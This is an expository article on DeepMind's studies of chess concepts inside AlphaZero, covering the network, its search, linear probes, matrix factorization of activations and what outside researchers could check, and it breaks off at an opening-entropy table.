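# DeepMind's studies of chess concepts inside AlphaZero, and what outsiders can check

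## How AlphaZero works and what a concept probe is

AlphaZero is a computer program that learns board games by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, introduced it in late 2017, with separately trained versions for chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The developers gave the chess version the rules but no human games and no advice on what makes a position good. Earlier chess programs relied heavily on such advice. Stockfish, one of the strongest, scored each position by adding up features that people had written, such as the mobility of the pieces. It searched about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched about 80,000. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero still lost none of the 100 games it played against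 Stockfish.

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, so it might have arrived at the ideas that human players use, at different ideas, or at some of each. DeepMind researchers have published two studies of this question. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the program for concepts that chess players already had. The journal PNAS published a revised version under the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022). In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that players might not have, and showed examples of them to four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess. PNAS published a version of that study in March 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

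### The network

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns a chess position into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The network's weights are the learned numbers that determine what these operations compute. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed afterward. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given position, so they change from one position to the next. Computing activations requires the weights, and anyone who has the weights can do it for any position.

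The Ruy Lopez, the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, will serve as an example. White's bishop attacks Black's knight on c6, and Black has two main replies. The pawn move 3…a6 attacks the bishop, while 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence, brings out the other knight and attacks White's pawn on e4. Many players today consider the two equally good.

The program first writes the position as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes, with one cell for each square of the board. Six planes, one for each kind of piece, show where the pieces of the player to move stand, and six more show the opponent's pieces. The plane for Black's knights, for example, holds a 1 on each square with a black knight and a 0 everywhere else. Two further planes record whether the position has occurred before, because a third occurrence allows a draw. The program makes this set of 14 planes for the current position and each of the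 seven before it, then adds seven planes for the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. That makes 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 planes. The Ruy Lopez game has passed through only six positions, so the two remaining sets of 14 planes hold zeros. Since Black is to move, the program turns the board round to Black's point of view.

The first layer of the network turns the 119 planes into 256 new ones, and each later layer computes another 256 from those it receives. Every layer therefore produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. Nobody assigned one plane to threats and another to weak pawns, and whatever the planes represent is learned in training.

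The network's main operation is a convolution, which computes the new number for a square from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The later layers are residual layers, which each apply two convolutions and add the result to the activations they received. In symbols, new = ReLU(old + g(old)), where g stands for the two convolutions and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The convolutions in the 19 residual layers contain about 22 million weights.

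With this design, information can travel at most two squares in each residual layer. The bishop on b5 is next to the knight on c6, so a very early layer can detect that attack. McGrath and colleagues point out that an attack along a whole diagonal needs several layers. Some facts about a position therefore become readable only deeper in the network.

After the last of these layers, the network splits into two short branches, called heads. The policy head produces 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 numbers, one for each of 73 ways to leave each square: 56 moves along the lines of a queen, 8 knight moves and 9 pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. The program sets the numbers for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is the policy prior, the network's move probabilities before any search. The value head produces one number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain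 win).

McGrath and colleagues published the policy priors of four fully trained networks for the Ruy Lopez position:

| Network | 3…Nf6 | 3…a6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

All four networks came from the same training procedure, but each started from different random weights. A training run is one complete training from a random start, and different runs end with different weights. These four runs also ended with opposite preferences about a famous opening. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during a run. McGrath and colleagues saved one every 1,000 training steps, so they could follow a network from random play to mastery.

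### Search and self-play

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the network to explore future moves. The search consists of many simulations (800 per move during training), each of which follows a path of moves and replies from the current position. At every step, the simulation favours moves with a high prior, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. At the end of the path, the network evaluates the position reached, and the search includes that value in the average for every move along the path. In match play, AlphaZero then chooses the move that the simulations visited most often, which is not always the one with the highest prior.

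The first simulations of the network that gave 92.8% to 3…Nf6 would mostly follow that move and White's likely answers to it. As the visits mount up, the search would also send some simulations to 3…a6, because it prefers rarely visited moves. If, as a hypothetical example, the positions after 3…Nf6 averaged −0.10 for Black and those after 3…a6 averaged +0.05, the search would direct more and more simulations to 3…a6. With enough simulations, that move could collect the most visits despite its prior of 2.0%. If the values favoured 3…Nf6 instead, the search would confirm the network's first choice.

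The network and the search can reach different evaluations because the search uses more information. The network evaluates a position in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The search also uses the network's evaluations of hundreds of later positions, including ones in which a tempting capture has turned out to lose a piece. According to Silver and colleagues, the search also averages over many positions, so errors in the network's value estimates tend to cancel out. The alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs instead takes the best move for each side at every turn, so it can carry the largest single error back to the move under consideration.

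A statement that "AlphaZero prefers" a move can therefore refer to the network's output alone or to the move chosen after search. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, and they warn that the move the network rates highest is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play with search. Their Ruy Lopez figures show four priors, not four moves chosen after search. Schut and colleagues used both the network and the search, comparing the line the search selected with inferior lines from the same search tree.

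The search also supplies the lessons from which the network learns. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, searching before each move, and stores every position together with the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result of the game (z). Training then adjusts the weights (θ) to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's value v was far from the actual result. The second is large when the policy prior p gave little probability to the moves that the search visited most. The third penalizes very large weights. Each adjustment moves the prior towards the moves that the search visited most. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. To keep the games varied, the program adds random noise to the priors and picks its early moves partly by chance.

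For chess, Silver and colleagues trained the network on 44 million games of this kind. This took only nine hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating games at the same time. Few outsiders could repeat the training on that hardware, and repeating it would not recover DeepMind's weights, because a new random start leads to a different network.

### Which network each study used

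The name AlphaZero covers several networks. Silver and colleagues trained their 2017 chess system for 700,000 steps, adjusting the weights at each step based on 4,096 positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In its *AlphaZero* announcement, DeepMind presented this paper as confirming and updating the preliminary results.

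For their concept study, McGrath and colleagues trained new networks for one million steps, a length they call arbitrary and slightly longer than the original training. They reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, four times rather than three times as in the 2017 system. The networks they examined therefore shared the method of the program that beat Stockfish, but not its weights. This difference can affect even the choice of a single move. In two of the ten match games that Silver and colleagues printed, AlphaZero had Black in the Ruy Lopez and answered 3…Nf6. Two of the four later networks gave that reply a probability of less than 8%.

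The study of new concepts, by Schut and colleagues, probably used the same network design as McGrath and colleagues, although the two papers describe the layers differently. McGrath and colleagues number 20 layers in the body of the network, the part before the two heads. Schut and colleagues describe a body of 19 residual blocks and continue the count into the heads, with layers 20 to 22 in the value head and layers 23 and 24 in the policy head. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site on chess software, describes AlphaZero's body as one ordinary convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks, which makes 20 layers if the ordinary one counts. The 2021 preprint by McGrath and colleagues supports this reading, because its formula for a residual layer applies only from layer 2 onwards.

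The studies number AlphaZero's layers differently. McGrath and colleagues use "layer 20" for the end of the body, which has 16,384 activations. In Schut and colleagues' numbering, the end of the body is layer 19, and layer 20 is the start of the value head, with 64 activations.

Networks with the same design can have different weights, as the four answers to the Ruy Lopez show. Schut and colleagues refer readers to the earlier study for a complete description of the network, but they do not identify the training run they used. They mention two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and a checkpoint from 16,000 steps into training, but do not link any of these to the runs of McGrath and colleagues. The two studies may have used the same network, but the papers do not establish this, so a result from one study cannot be assumed to hold for the network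 in the other.

### Linear probes

A layer's 16,384 activations are unlabeled, so researchers use probes to find out what information they contain. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict the value of a concept while the network stays unchanged. For example, a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

To build this probe, researchers collect many positions and use an ordinary computer program to label each one by whether the capture is possible. They run the positions through the network, record the activations of the chosen layer, and find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. Then they test it on positions not used in the fitting. McGrath and colleagues did this for a large set of human concepts and scored the results so that they could compare layers and checkpoints.

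The board position determines whether a queen can be captured, so the network adds no new facts, but it can put the facts into a form that is easier to read. In the input planes, the answer depends on the combination of where the queen stands, which enemy pieces could attack it, and whether anything blocks the way. A simple sum over squares handles such combinations badly. If a sum over the activations of layer 10 gives the right answer far more often than a sum over the input, the layers in between have computed much of the answer.

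A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information to choose its moves. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that a high score on new positions cannot rule out the second, because the same correlation may hold in those positions too.

### Recomputation, replication and extension

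Outsiders could check these studies in three ways, and each has different requirements.

Recomputation means running the same analysis on the same network to check whether it gives the published numbers. Someone with that network's weights could enter the Ruy Lopez position and see whether the prior for 3…Nf6 is 92.8%. This would catch a mistake in the calculation or the reporting, but would not show whether other networks behave the same way.

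Replication means running the same kind of analysis on another network to see whether the finding holds there. A researcher could fit the queen-capture probe to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's published method, and check whether the prediction again improves through the early layers. A similar result would suggest that networks of this type generally show the pattern, but a different result would not prove the original finding wrong, because the two networks have different weights.

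Extension means running a new analysis on the original network. For example, one could run a full search from the Ruy Lopez position with each of the four networks and record whether their results still differ after 800 simulations. Like recomputation, this requires AlphaZero's weights, which DeepMind is not known to have released.

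## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero's weights, which let them fit linear probes for about 200 human chess concepts at every layer of the network's body and at many checkpoints. Their 2021 preprint, last revised in August 2022, contains more detail on the probes and a long discussion of their limits. The version of record, published in PNAS in November 2022, is shorter and makes several claims more weakly than the preprint does.

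### Concepts and positions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number for a probe to predict. The bishop-pair function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if not. Other functions return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or decimal scores.

Many of the scores come from the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of the engine. The material term gives each piece a value that depends on the phase of the game, and the imbalance term adjusts for combinations such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. Other terms cover mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from this evaluation, including the total score. Many terms have separate versions for the player to move, the opponent and the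 difference between them, as well as for the middlegame and the endgame. A "phased" version blends the middlegame and endgame versions according to how far the game has progressed.

DeepMind deliberately chose an old engine, Stockfish 8. It had been AlphaZero's opponent in its evaluation matches, and *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, had already compared the two programs' play. A current version would also have been less useful as a source of concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, notes that Stockfish relied mainly on its hand-written evaluation until version 12 in 2020, when a neural network took over that job.

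The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves. These include forks, pins, open files, many features of pawn structure, and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. One small group records whether the next move of the human game captured a piece on a given square, such as e3 or g5. These do not quite fit the definition of a concept, because the position alone does not determine the next move.

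McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess database company. They computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position and removed duplicates. For each concept with a range of values, they sampled 100,000 positions for fitting the probe, 30,000 for choosing its settings and 30,000 for the final test. They split the data by position rather than by game, so positions from the same game could fall on both sides of the split. This probably had little effect, because the 160,000 sampled positions average fewer than two per game.

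For yes/no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positions with and without the feature. Some features are rare, so this left fewer positions for fitting, in one case as few as 50,363.

The researchers used the same positions from human games for every checkpoint. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as the program improved, and a probe's score could have risen for that reason alone.

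### Fitting the probes

Let z stand for the 16,384 activations of one layer for one position, and c for the true value of the concept. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, w, and adds a constant b. (These weights belong to the probe, not to the network.) There are two forms:

g(z) = w·z + b, for concepts with a range of values

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), for yes/no concepts, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

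The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the result can serve as the probability of a yes. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

The first part is the average squared error. In the second, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, and λ sets how much each unit of weight adds to the total. This L1 penalty drives most of the weights to exactly zero, so the finished probe uses only a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues chose λ separately for each probe by trying a few values (0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for concepts with a range of values) on positions they had set aside for this.

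The researchers kept the probe so simple for two reasons. With 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 examples, an unpenalized probe could fit chance patterns in the sample. A more powerful probe could compute the concept itself from raw piece positions, so its success would reveal little about the network.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, depth and checkpoint. With 209 concepts and 21 depths (the input and 20 layers), each checkpoint required 4,389 probes.

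### Scores and baselines

For concepts with a range of values, the score is the coefficient of determination, r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose four test positions have true values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The mean of the true values is 2.5.

| True value | Prediction | Squared error | Squared deviation from the mean |
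|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers 2.5 scores 0.

For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. Guessing gets half of a balanced test set right and scores 0, while 90% correct gives 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The two scales have the same end points, so the researchers can plot all concepts in the same way, but a score of 0.8 on one scale is not equivalent to 0.8 on the other.

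A balanced test set can also make a probe for a rare feature look more useful than it is. If a feature occurs in 10 of 1,000 ordinary positions, and a probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the feature is there, it would find 9 of the 10 positions and raise 99 false alarms among the other 990. Its score of 0.8 on the balanced set would still be good evidence that the activations carry relevant information, but the probe would be too unreliable to use as a detector.

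A score means little without something to compare it with. McGrath and colleagues give three baselines:

- **The raw input.** They fit the same kind of probe to the planes that enter the network. A concept that already scores well there needs no help from the network.
- **An untrained network.** The checkpoint at step 0 has random weights. It still turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and this larger set could make a concept easier to predict by chance.
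- **Random labels.** They replace the concept with random numbers and fit a probe to those. It scores zero at every layer and checkpoint.

The first two baselines provide most of the evidence. If a score is low for the input and low at step 0 but high in the trained network, training has changed the activations in a way that matters for the concept. The random labels are a weaker control. Probing controls come from research on language models, where the concern is that a probe can learn a task by itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, credits Hewitt and Liang with introducing random-label tasks to measure this. In the chess study, every position received its own random number, so nothing learned from one position could help with another, and a score of zero on new positions was almost guaranteed. That score shows that the scoring procedure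 worked, but the probe's simplicity is better protection against it learning the task by itself.

### What the network learned, when and where

The researchers plotted the scores for each concept as a surface, with network layer on one axis, training step on the other, and score as the height. They call these what–when–where plots. A slice along the layer axis shows how deep in the network a concept becomes predictable, and a slice along the training axis shows when this happens.

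In many of the plots, scores are low for the input and for the untrained network, and they often stay low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. Later in training, they rise steeply over the first layers and then level off, typically by layer 10. The total Stockfish score follows this pattern with slightly different timing. According to the preprint, its r² starts to climb after 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps onwards, and stops rising at about 128,000 steps. A weighted sum of a few of AlphaZero's activations could thus reproduce most of the variation in Stockfish's score, even though AlphaZero had never received Stockfish's evaluations.

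The probes for check, threats and the capture of the opponent's queen also improve gradually over the early layers. This is partly due to the network's design. McGrath and colleagues point out that information moves only a short distance across the board in each layer, so the probe detects a queen capture from the far side of the board in a later layer than a capture by a piece next to the queen.

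McGrath and colleagues interpret the rising scores as a sign that the layers make information about the concept more accessible. They describe the change using predictive V-information, a measure of the information that a limited observer can extract. If the observer can use only weighted sums, this measure is proportional to the r² of the best possible sum.

The L1 penalty complicates this reading, as the material difference, one of the simplest concepts, shows. It is the player's total minus the opponent's, counting pawns as 1 point, knights and bishops as 3, rooks as 5 and queens as 9. This difference is an exact weighted sum of the input planes, so an unpenalized probe would score 1 on the input alone. Yet McGrath and colleagues found that the material difference becomes predictable only after training, and more so with depth.

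The exact formula needs a weight for every piece on every square, and the sizes of these weights add up to 2,656. At the smallest λ, 0.003, they add a penalty of about 8, the same as for misjudging every position by nearly three pawns. The fitting procedure therefore produces a cruder sum with smaller weights. Each player's own material varies far more over a game, from 39 points at the start to almost nothing in some endgames, so an accurate formula reduces the error by enough to justify the same penalty. The researchers could predict each player's own material at every layer, including the input.

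A rising score can therefore mean that the network has computed something that no weighted sum of the input could provide, or that it has gathered scattered facts into a few activations. The preprint gives the second explanation for the material difference, which it describes as compactly encoded in the later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a later chess network, cites the bishop pair as a concept that AlphaZero represents most clearly late in training, in the middle to late layers. The second explanation may apply here too, because a player with two bishops almost always has one on each colour, so counting bishops in the input would nearly always show whether the player has the pair. Queen captures and mate threats depend on how several pieces stand in relation to one another, so no similar count would detect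 them, and their rising scores are better evidence of computation.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run, published a full second set of plots, and found that the concepts developed in a remarkably consistent way across the two runs. Readers can compare the plots only by eye, because the text gives no measure of how closely they agree. Still, the repeat makes it unlikely that the main pattern was an accident of one random start. The same group ran both trainings with the same settings, so the result applies to AlphaZero's training procedure and not necessarily to other chess networks.

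### Concepts that fade and concepts that never appear

Some concepts become predictable in the early layers and then less predictable in later ones. In well-trained networks, Stockfish's terms for threats, material and imbalance follow this pattern. For material, the decline in later layers appears after about 100,000 training steps, when AlphaZero is already strong.

The decline contrasts with the result that made linear probes popular. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that a network's target categories became steadily easier to separate with each layer. They attributed this to training, which requires the last layer to separate those categories. AlphaZero's training does not require its last layers to encode Stockfish's terms. Those layers have to produce move probabilities and a value, and they can drop information that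 no longer helps produce them.

McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the fading. Later layers may use the information and then discard it, or they may keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. They suggest that in both cases the concept is probably an intermediate result. For material, they add that AlphaZero may come to evaluate it differently from Stockfish, as Sadler and Regan had concluded from its games. The plots are consistent with all of these explanations, but they show that a researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

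Some other concepts never become predictable. One example is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. Human players care about this number because such pawns block the bishop. Its score stays low even at its peak, and a few other concepts stay near zero throughout. Concepts about pawns are over-represented in this group.

AlphaZero may still represent these features even though the probes predict them poorly. McGrath and colleagues suspect the L1 penalty, which limits how many weights a probe uses, because there are more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe may need many weights to track them. They give the hypothetical example of a plane of activations that has a positive number on the queen's square whenever the opponent can capture the queen. The plane contains all the information, but a probe limited to a few weights will place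 them on the squares where queens are most often captured and miss threats to the queen on other squares.

The researchers argue that the penalty is necessary with so many activations. They list other methods that might do better, including probes that adapt their sparsity to the data, but did not try them. For now, a high score is much more informative than a low one. *Excess Separability* describes a similar general view among probing researchers, that a failed linear probe shows only that a weighted sum could not recover the property at that point in the network.

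### Black's queen and the evidence for look-ahead

McGrath and colleagues also studied the positions where an otherwise accurate probe made its largest errors. The probe predicts Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network, and they selected its errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated the position more favourably for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

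The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two programs search. When Stockfish reaches a position in the middle of an exchange, it searches further until the captures are over, so its evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. An AlphaZero simulation can stop halfway through an exchange, and the network then has to evaluate the position as it stands. If the network counted the pieces on the board and ignored the coming capture, its evaluation would be wrong by a whole queen. Its activations may therefore combine material with what is about to happen to it, in which case the output of a probe that reads them would differ from Stockfish's evaluation.

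This explanation is plausible, and the researchers did not choose the example for its result. According to the preprint, it was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they did not adjust the cut-off. But 12 positions is a small sample, and the argument would be stronger with a count of how often White can take the queen in positions the probe scored accurately. The researchers also concede that many prediction errors are probably simple failures of the probe.

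According to the preprint, White can often take the queen in these positions without any exchange. The PNAS article instead describes White as able to recapture it as part of an exchange sequence, and presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

The mate threat concept provides more evidence of look-ahead. It is true if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Unlike most concepts, it becomes more predictable all the way through the network. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that training has built at least a one-move look-ahead into the network itself, and that the network models the opponent's possible moves and their consequences. In PNAS, they claim only that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded."

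The probe shows that the network's activations contain information about a position one move away, but not how the network computes it. A program could detect a mate threat by trying each of the opponent's moves, or by recognizing a pattern, such as a queen and a bishop aimed at the same square beside the king. The probe would give the same score in either case. Finding this information in the activations is still surprising, because AlphaZero has a separate search that looks ahead. To find out how the information gets there, researchers have to interfere with the network's computation, as later work on Leela Chess Zero did.

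### From concepts to AlphaZero's value

The probes connect concepts with activations and leave out the network's output. In a separate experiment, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value for a position from human concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, w holds one weight for each concept, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and +1, the same range as AlphaZero's own value. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, on 100,000 positions.

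They first used only how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. For example, suppose the pawn's weight is 0.2, the knight's is 0.6, and b is 0. An extra pawn then gives a predicted value of tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20, and an extra knight gives tanh(0.6) ≈ 0.54. The knight's weight is three times the pawn's, so the knight is worth three pawns. In the experiment, after about 128,000 training steps, the relative values of all the pieces approached the ones chess players commonly use, which nobody had given AlphaZero.

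The piece weights depend slightly on the fitting method. McGrath and colleagues minimized absolute errors because minimizing squared errors, the more common choice, systematically gave weights that were too low.

They then replaced the piece counts with six Stockfish terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable. This experiment covered three training runs, one more than the probes did. At the start of training, no weight differed significantly from zero. By 2,000 steps, the weights for material and space did. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards, about when the probes for these concepts began to succeed. The weight for imbalance stayed minimal throughout.

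The preprint and the PNAS article give different answers about when AlphaZero learned concepts such as space. In the preprint, material "begins to be used" at 16,000 steps, and space emerges late in training with a comparatively low weight. The PNAS article reports when each weight became statistically distinguishable from zero, which for space was at 2,000 steps. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because a weight can be distinguishable from zero and still be small.

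These weights are also hard to interpret because the Stockfish terms overlap. A player with an extra rook usually has more mobility too, so the fitting procedure has to divide the shared effect between the material and mobility terms. A weight near zero means a term adds little to the prediction once the other five are known. For imbalance, the result does agree with the probes, which could no longer predict the concept from the last layer before the heads. McGrath and colleagues say this is consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the evaluation.

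### From "predictable" to "represented" to "used"

The experiments measure whether human concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations. In PNAS, McGrath and colleagues conclude cautiously that many of these concepts can be reconstructed from the activations "at least in part," where the preprint had "reliably." Both versions also describe the network as representing concepts. In the preprint, they explicitly assume that a concept is represented when a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict it.

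McGrath and colleagues accept that no probe score between 0 and 1 separates a concept that is present from one that is absent, so any cutoff is a matter of judgement. They treat a sharp jump in score between checkpoints or layers as better evidence than any single score. This is reasonable, since the probes being compared differ only in the activations they receive.

Stockfish's term for threats combines a list of threats with a judgement of how much each one matters, so a middling score for it has at least two possible causes. AlphaZero may not register some of the threats, or it may register them all but weigh them differently. The researchers reply that probes for specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, succeed, so the components do seem to be there. They also admit that Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary standard. Another engine or a later version would give different numbers, and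 no grandmaster's judgement is the same as Stockfish's. A high score for king safety therefore ties AlphaZero to one formula, written by human programmers, that human players might dispute.

A probe can also score highly by detecting something correlated with the concept. Suppose the network did not represent whether the opponent's queen can be captured, but did represent whether that queen has advanced far into the other player's half of the board. Advanced queens are in danger more often, so a probe for capturable queens could score well above zero by using the information about advancement. McGrath and colleagues consider what it would take to rule out such confounders.

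The usual remedy is to change the concept while keeping everything else the same, but this is difficult in chess. For example, when a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, the rook can capture the queen. Moving the queen off the line would prevent the capture but expose the king to check, so one concept cannot change without the other. Researchers could instead leave the board alone and alter the activations that the probe reads. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and that the later layers may then compute nonsense.

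There is less evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts than that it represents them. Linear probes have some appeal for studying use, because the network's own layers also begin with weighted sums, so anything a probe can read is in principle available to the next layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) describes a common belief that linear probes reveal features the network uses while more complex ones may find features it does not, and warns that some assumptions of this kind are better founded than others. Even information that is available to later layers may go unused, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing, as explained in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.

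The value regression also doesn't show whether AlphaZero uses what a probe finds, because it takes its concept values from Stockfish's code and the researchers' piece counts, not from the activations. AlphaZero's value could rise with king safety, and a probe could find king safety in layer 10, even if the activations the probe reads had no effect on the value. Measuring the moves a network prefers would give a different kind of evidence. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* did this with Stockfish's concepts, calculating how much the moves favoured at each layer would be expected to change the concepts' values.

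Testing whether AlphaZero uses a concept requires changing its activations and observing the output. McGrath and colleagues did not do this, but in a later study of new concepts, DeepMind researchers amplified concept vectors inside AlphaZero and checked the effect on its moves.

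## Observing AlphaZero's activations and play during training

McGrath and colleagues chose the concepts for their probes in advance, so the probes could find only ideas that somebody had already programmed. Other parts of the study did not depend on such a list. The researchers broke the activations into recurring patterns and then tried to interpret them. They also tracked which opening moves the network preferred as training went on, and asked Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, to study games between checkpoints.

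### Splitting the activations into factors

Each layer in the body of the network produces 256 numbers for every square of the board. Many of these numbers tend to be high together, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is a method for finding such groups. It treats one layer at a time:

1. Run many positions through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Write the 256 numbers for each square as one row of a table, Z. A thousand positions would give 64,000 rows.
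3. Find two smaller tables, Ω and F, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is as close as possible to Z.

In symbols, Z ≈ ΩF. McGrath and colleagues used 36 factors per layer, so F has 36 rows, one per factor. Each factor is a fixed mixture of the 256 planes. Ω holds 36 numbers for each square, which give the amount of each factor there.

A small example has three planes and two factors, A = (1, 2, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1). If the activations on one square are (2, 4, 1), they equal 2 × A + 1 × B. If the activations on another square are (1, 2, 3), they equal 1 × A + 3 × B. Two numbers describe each square instead of three. In AlphaZero, 36 numbers replace 256, so the match is only approximate.

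The method suits this network because ReLU sets negative activations to zero. Amounts that cannot be negative cannot cancel each other out, so researchers can plot one factor's 64 amounts for a position as a heat map of the board and see which squares stand out. Each of the 20 layers has 36 factors, which makes 720 factors to interpret.

McGrath and colleagues could interpret some of the factors, including ones that highlight squares the opponent's pieces threaten or could move to, and one that may help to select the player's own move. A ChessBase article about the study also describes factors that show the opponent's threats and good candidate moves for the player. The researchers did not set the method to look for threats or moves, so these factors add a different kind of support for the probe results. They also make sense in chess, since choosing a move requires information about where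 the pieces can go.

These interpretations still depend on a person recognizing patterns in heat maps. A factor that seems to show "squares the opponent attacks" might instead show squares near the opponent's pieces, and the two look alike in many positions. A researcher could test the label by computing the attacked squares with an ordinary chess program and comparing them with the factor over thousands of positions, including some where the two sets of squares differ clearly.

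Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. One possible reason is that the network's design lets information cross the whole board within a few residual layers, so the number on a late-layer square may depend on pieces anywhere, and a person can no longer see a rule in the heat map. Another possible reason is that the human concepts used by McGrath and colleagues mainly describe what the early layers do, which they infer from the levelling off of their probe scores. They conclude that the later layers call for new methods of discovering concepts.

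Some of the unexplained factors may also result from the method. The researchers chose to use 36 factors, and a different number would merge some and split others. A factor could therefore combine two unrelated things that the network represents separately, and no chess concept would match it.

Kramnik was more inclined to suspect that human players are at fault. In Doggers's news report on the study, *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, he said that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in patterns that make little sense to people, and that players might be missing something important. That is possible, but an unexplained factor is weak evidence for it. To establish that a factor contains chess knowledge people lack, someone would have to show that it affects AlphaZero's moves and that those moves are good.

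Thomas McGrath told ChessBase that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet" and that the researchers did not know how these factors relate to one another. On the forum LessWrong, one author of the study by McGrath and colleagues said that the paper had done little interpretability itself and had mainly studied whether interpretability should be possible in principle.

The preprint also includes a simpler analysis, which relates single activations to the input planes. The covariance of an input x and an activation a is

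cov(x, a) = average of (x − mean of x)(a − mean of a)

over many positions. If an activation tends to be higher when there is a black queen on d8, its covariance with that cell of the input is positive. The calculation can thus show which pieces on which squares go along with an activation. It considers one input cell at a time, however, and most chess concepts depend on combinations. An activation that responds whenever a bishop attacks a queen would have only a weak covariance with any one bishop square or queen square, because the attack can happen all over the board. The PNAS article leaves this analysis out of its main text.

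### How widely AlphaZero spreads its first moves

The policy prior gives a more direct view of what the network has learned to do. White has 20 possible first moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely the prior spreads its probability over them, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each move, and the entropy H is in bits. If all 20 moves are equally likely, H = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. If one move is certain, H = 0. Four moves with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give 1.75 bits. The number 2ᴴ is often easier to picture, because it is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

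The researchers computed the entropy for three training runs and for recorded human games in the ChessBase database:

| | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
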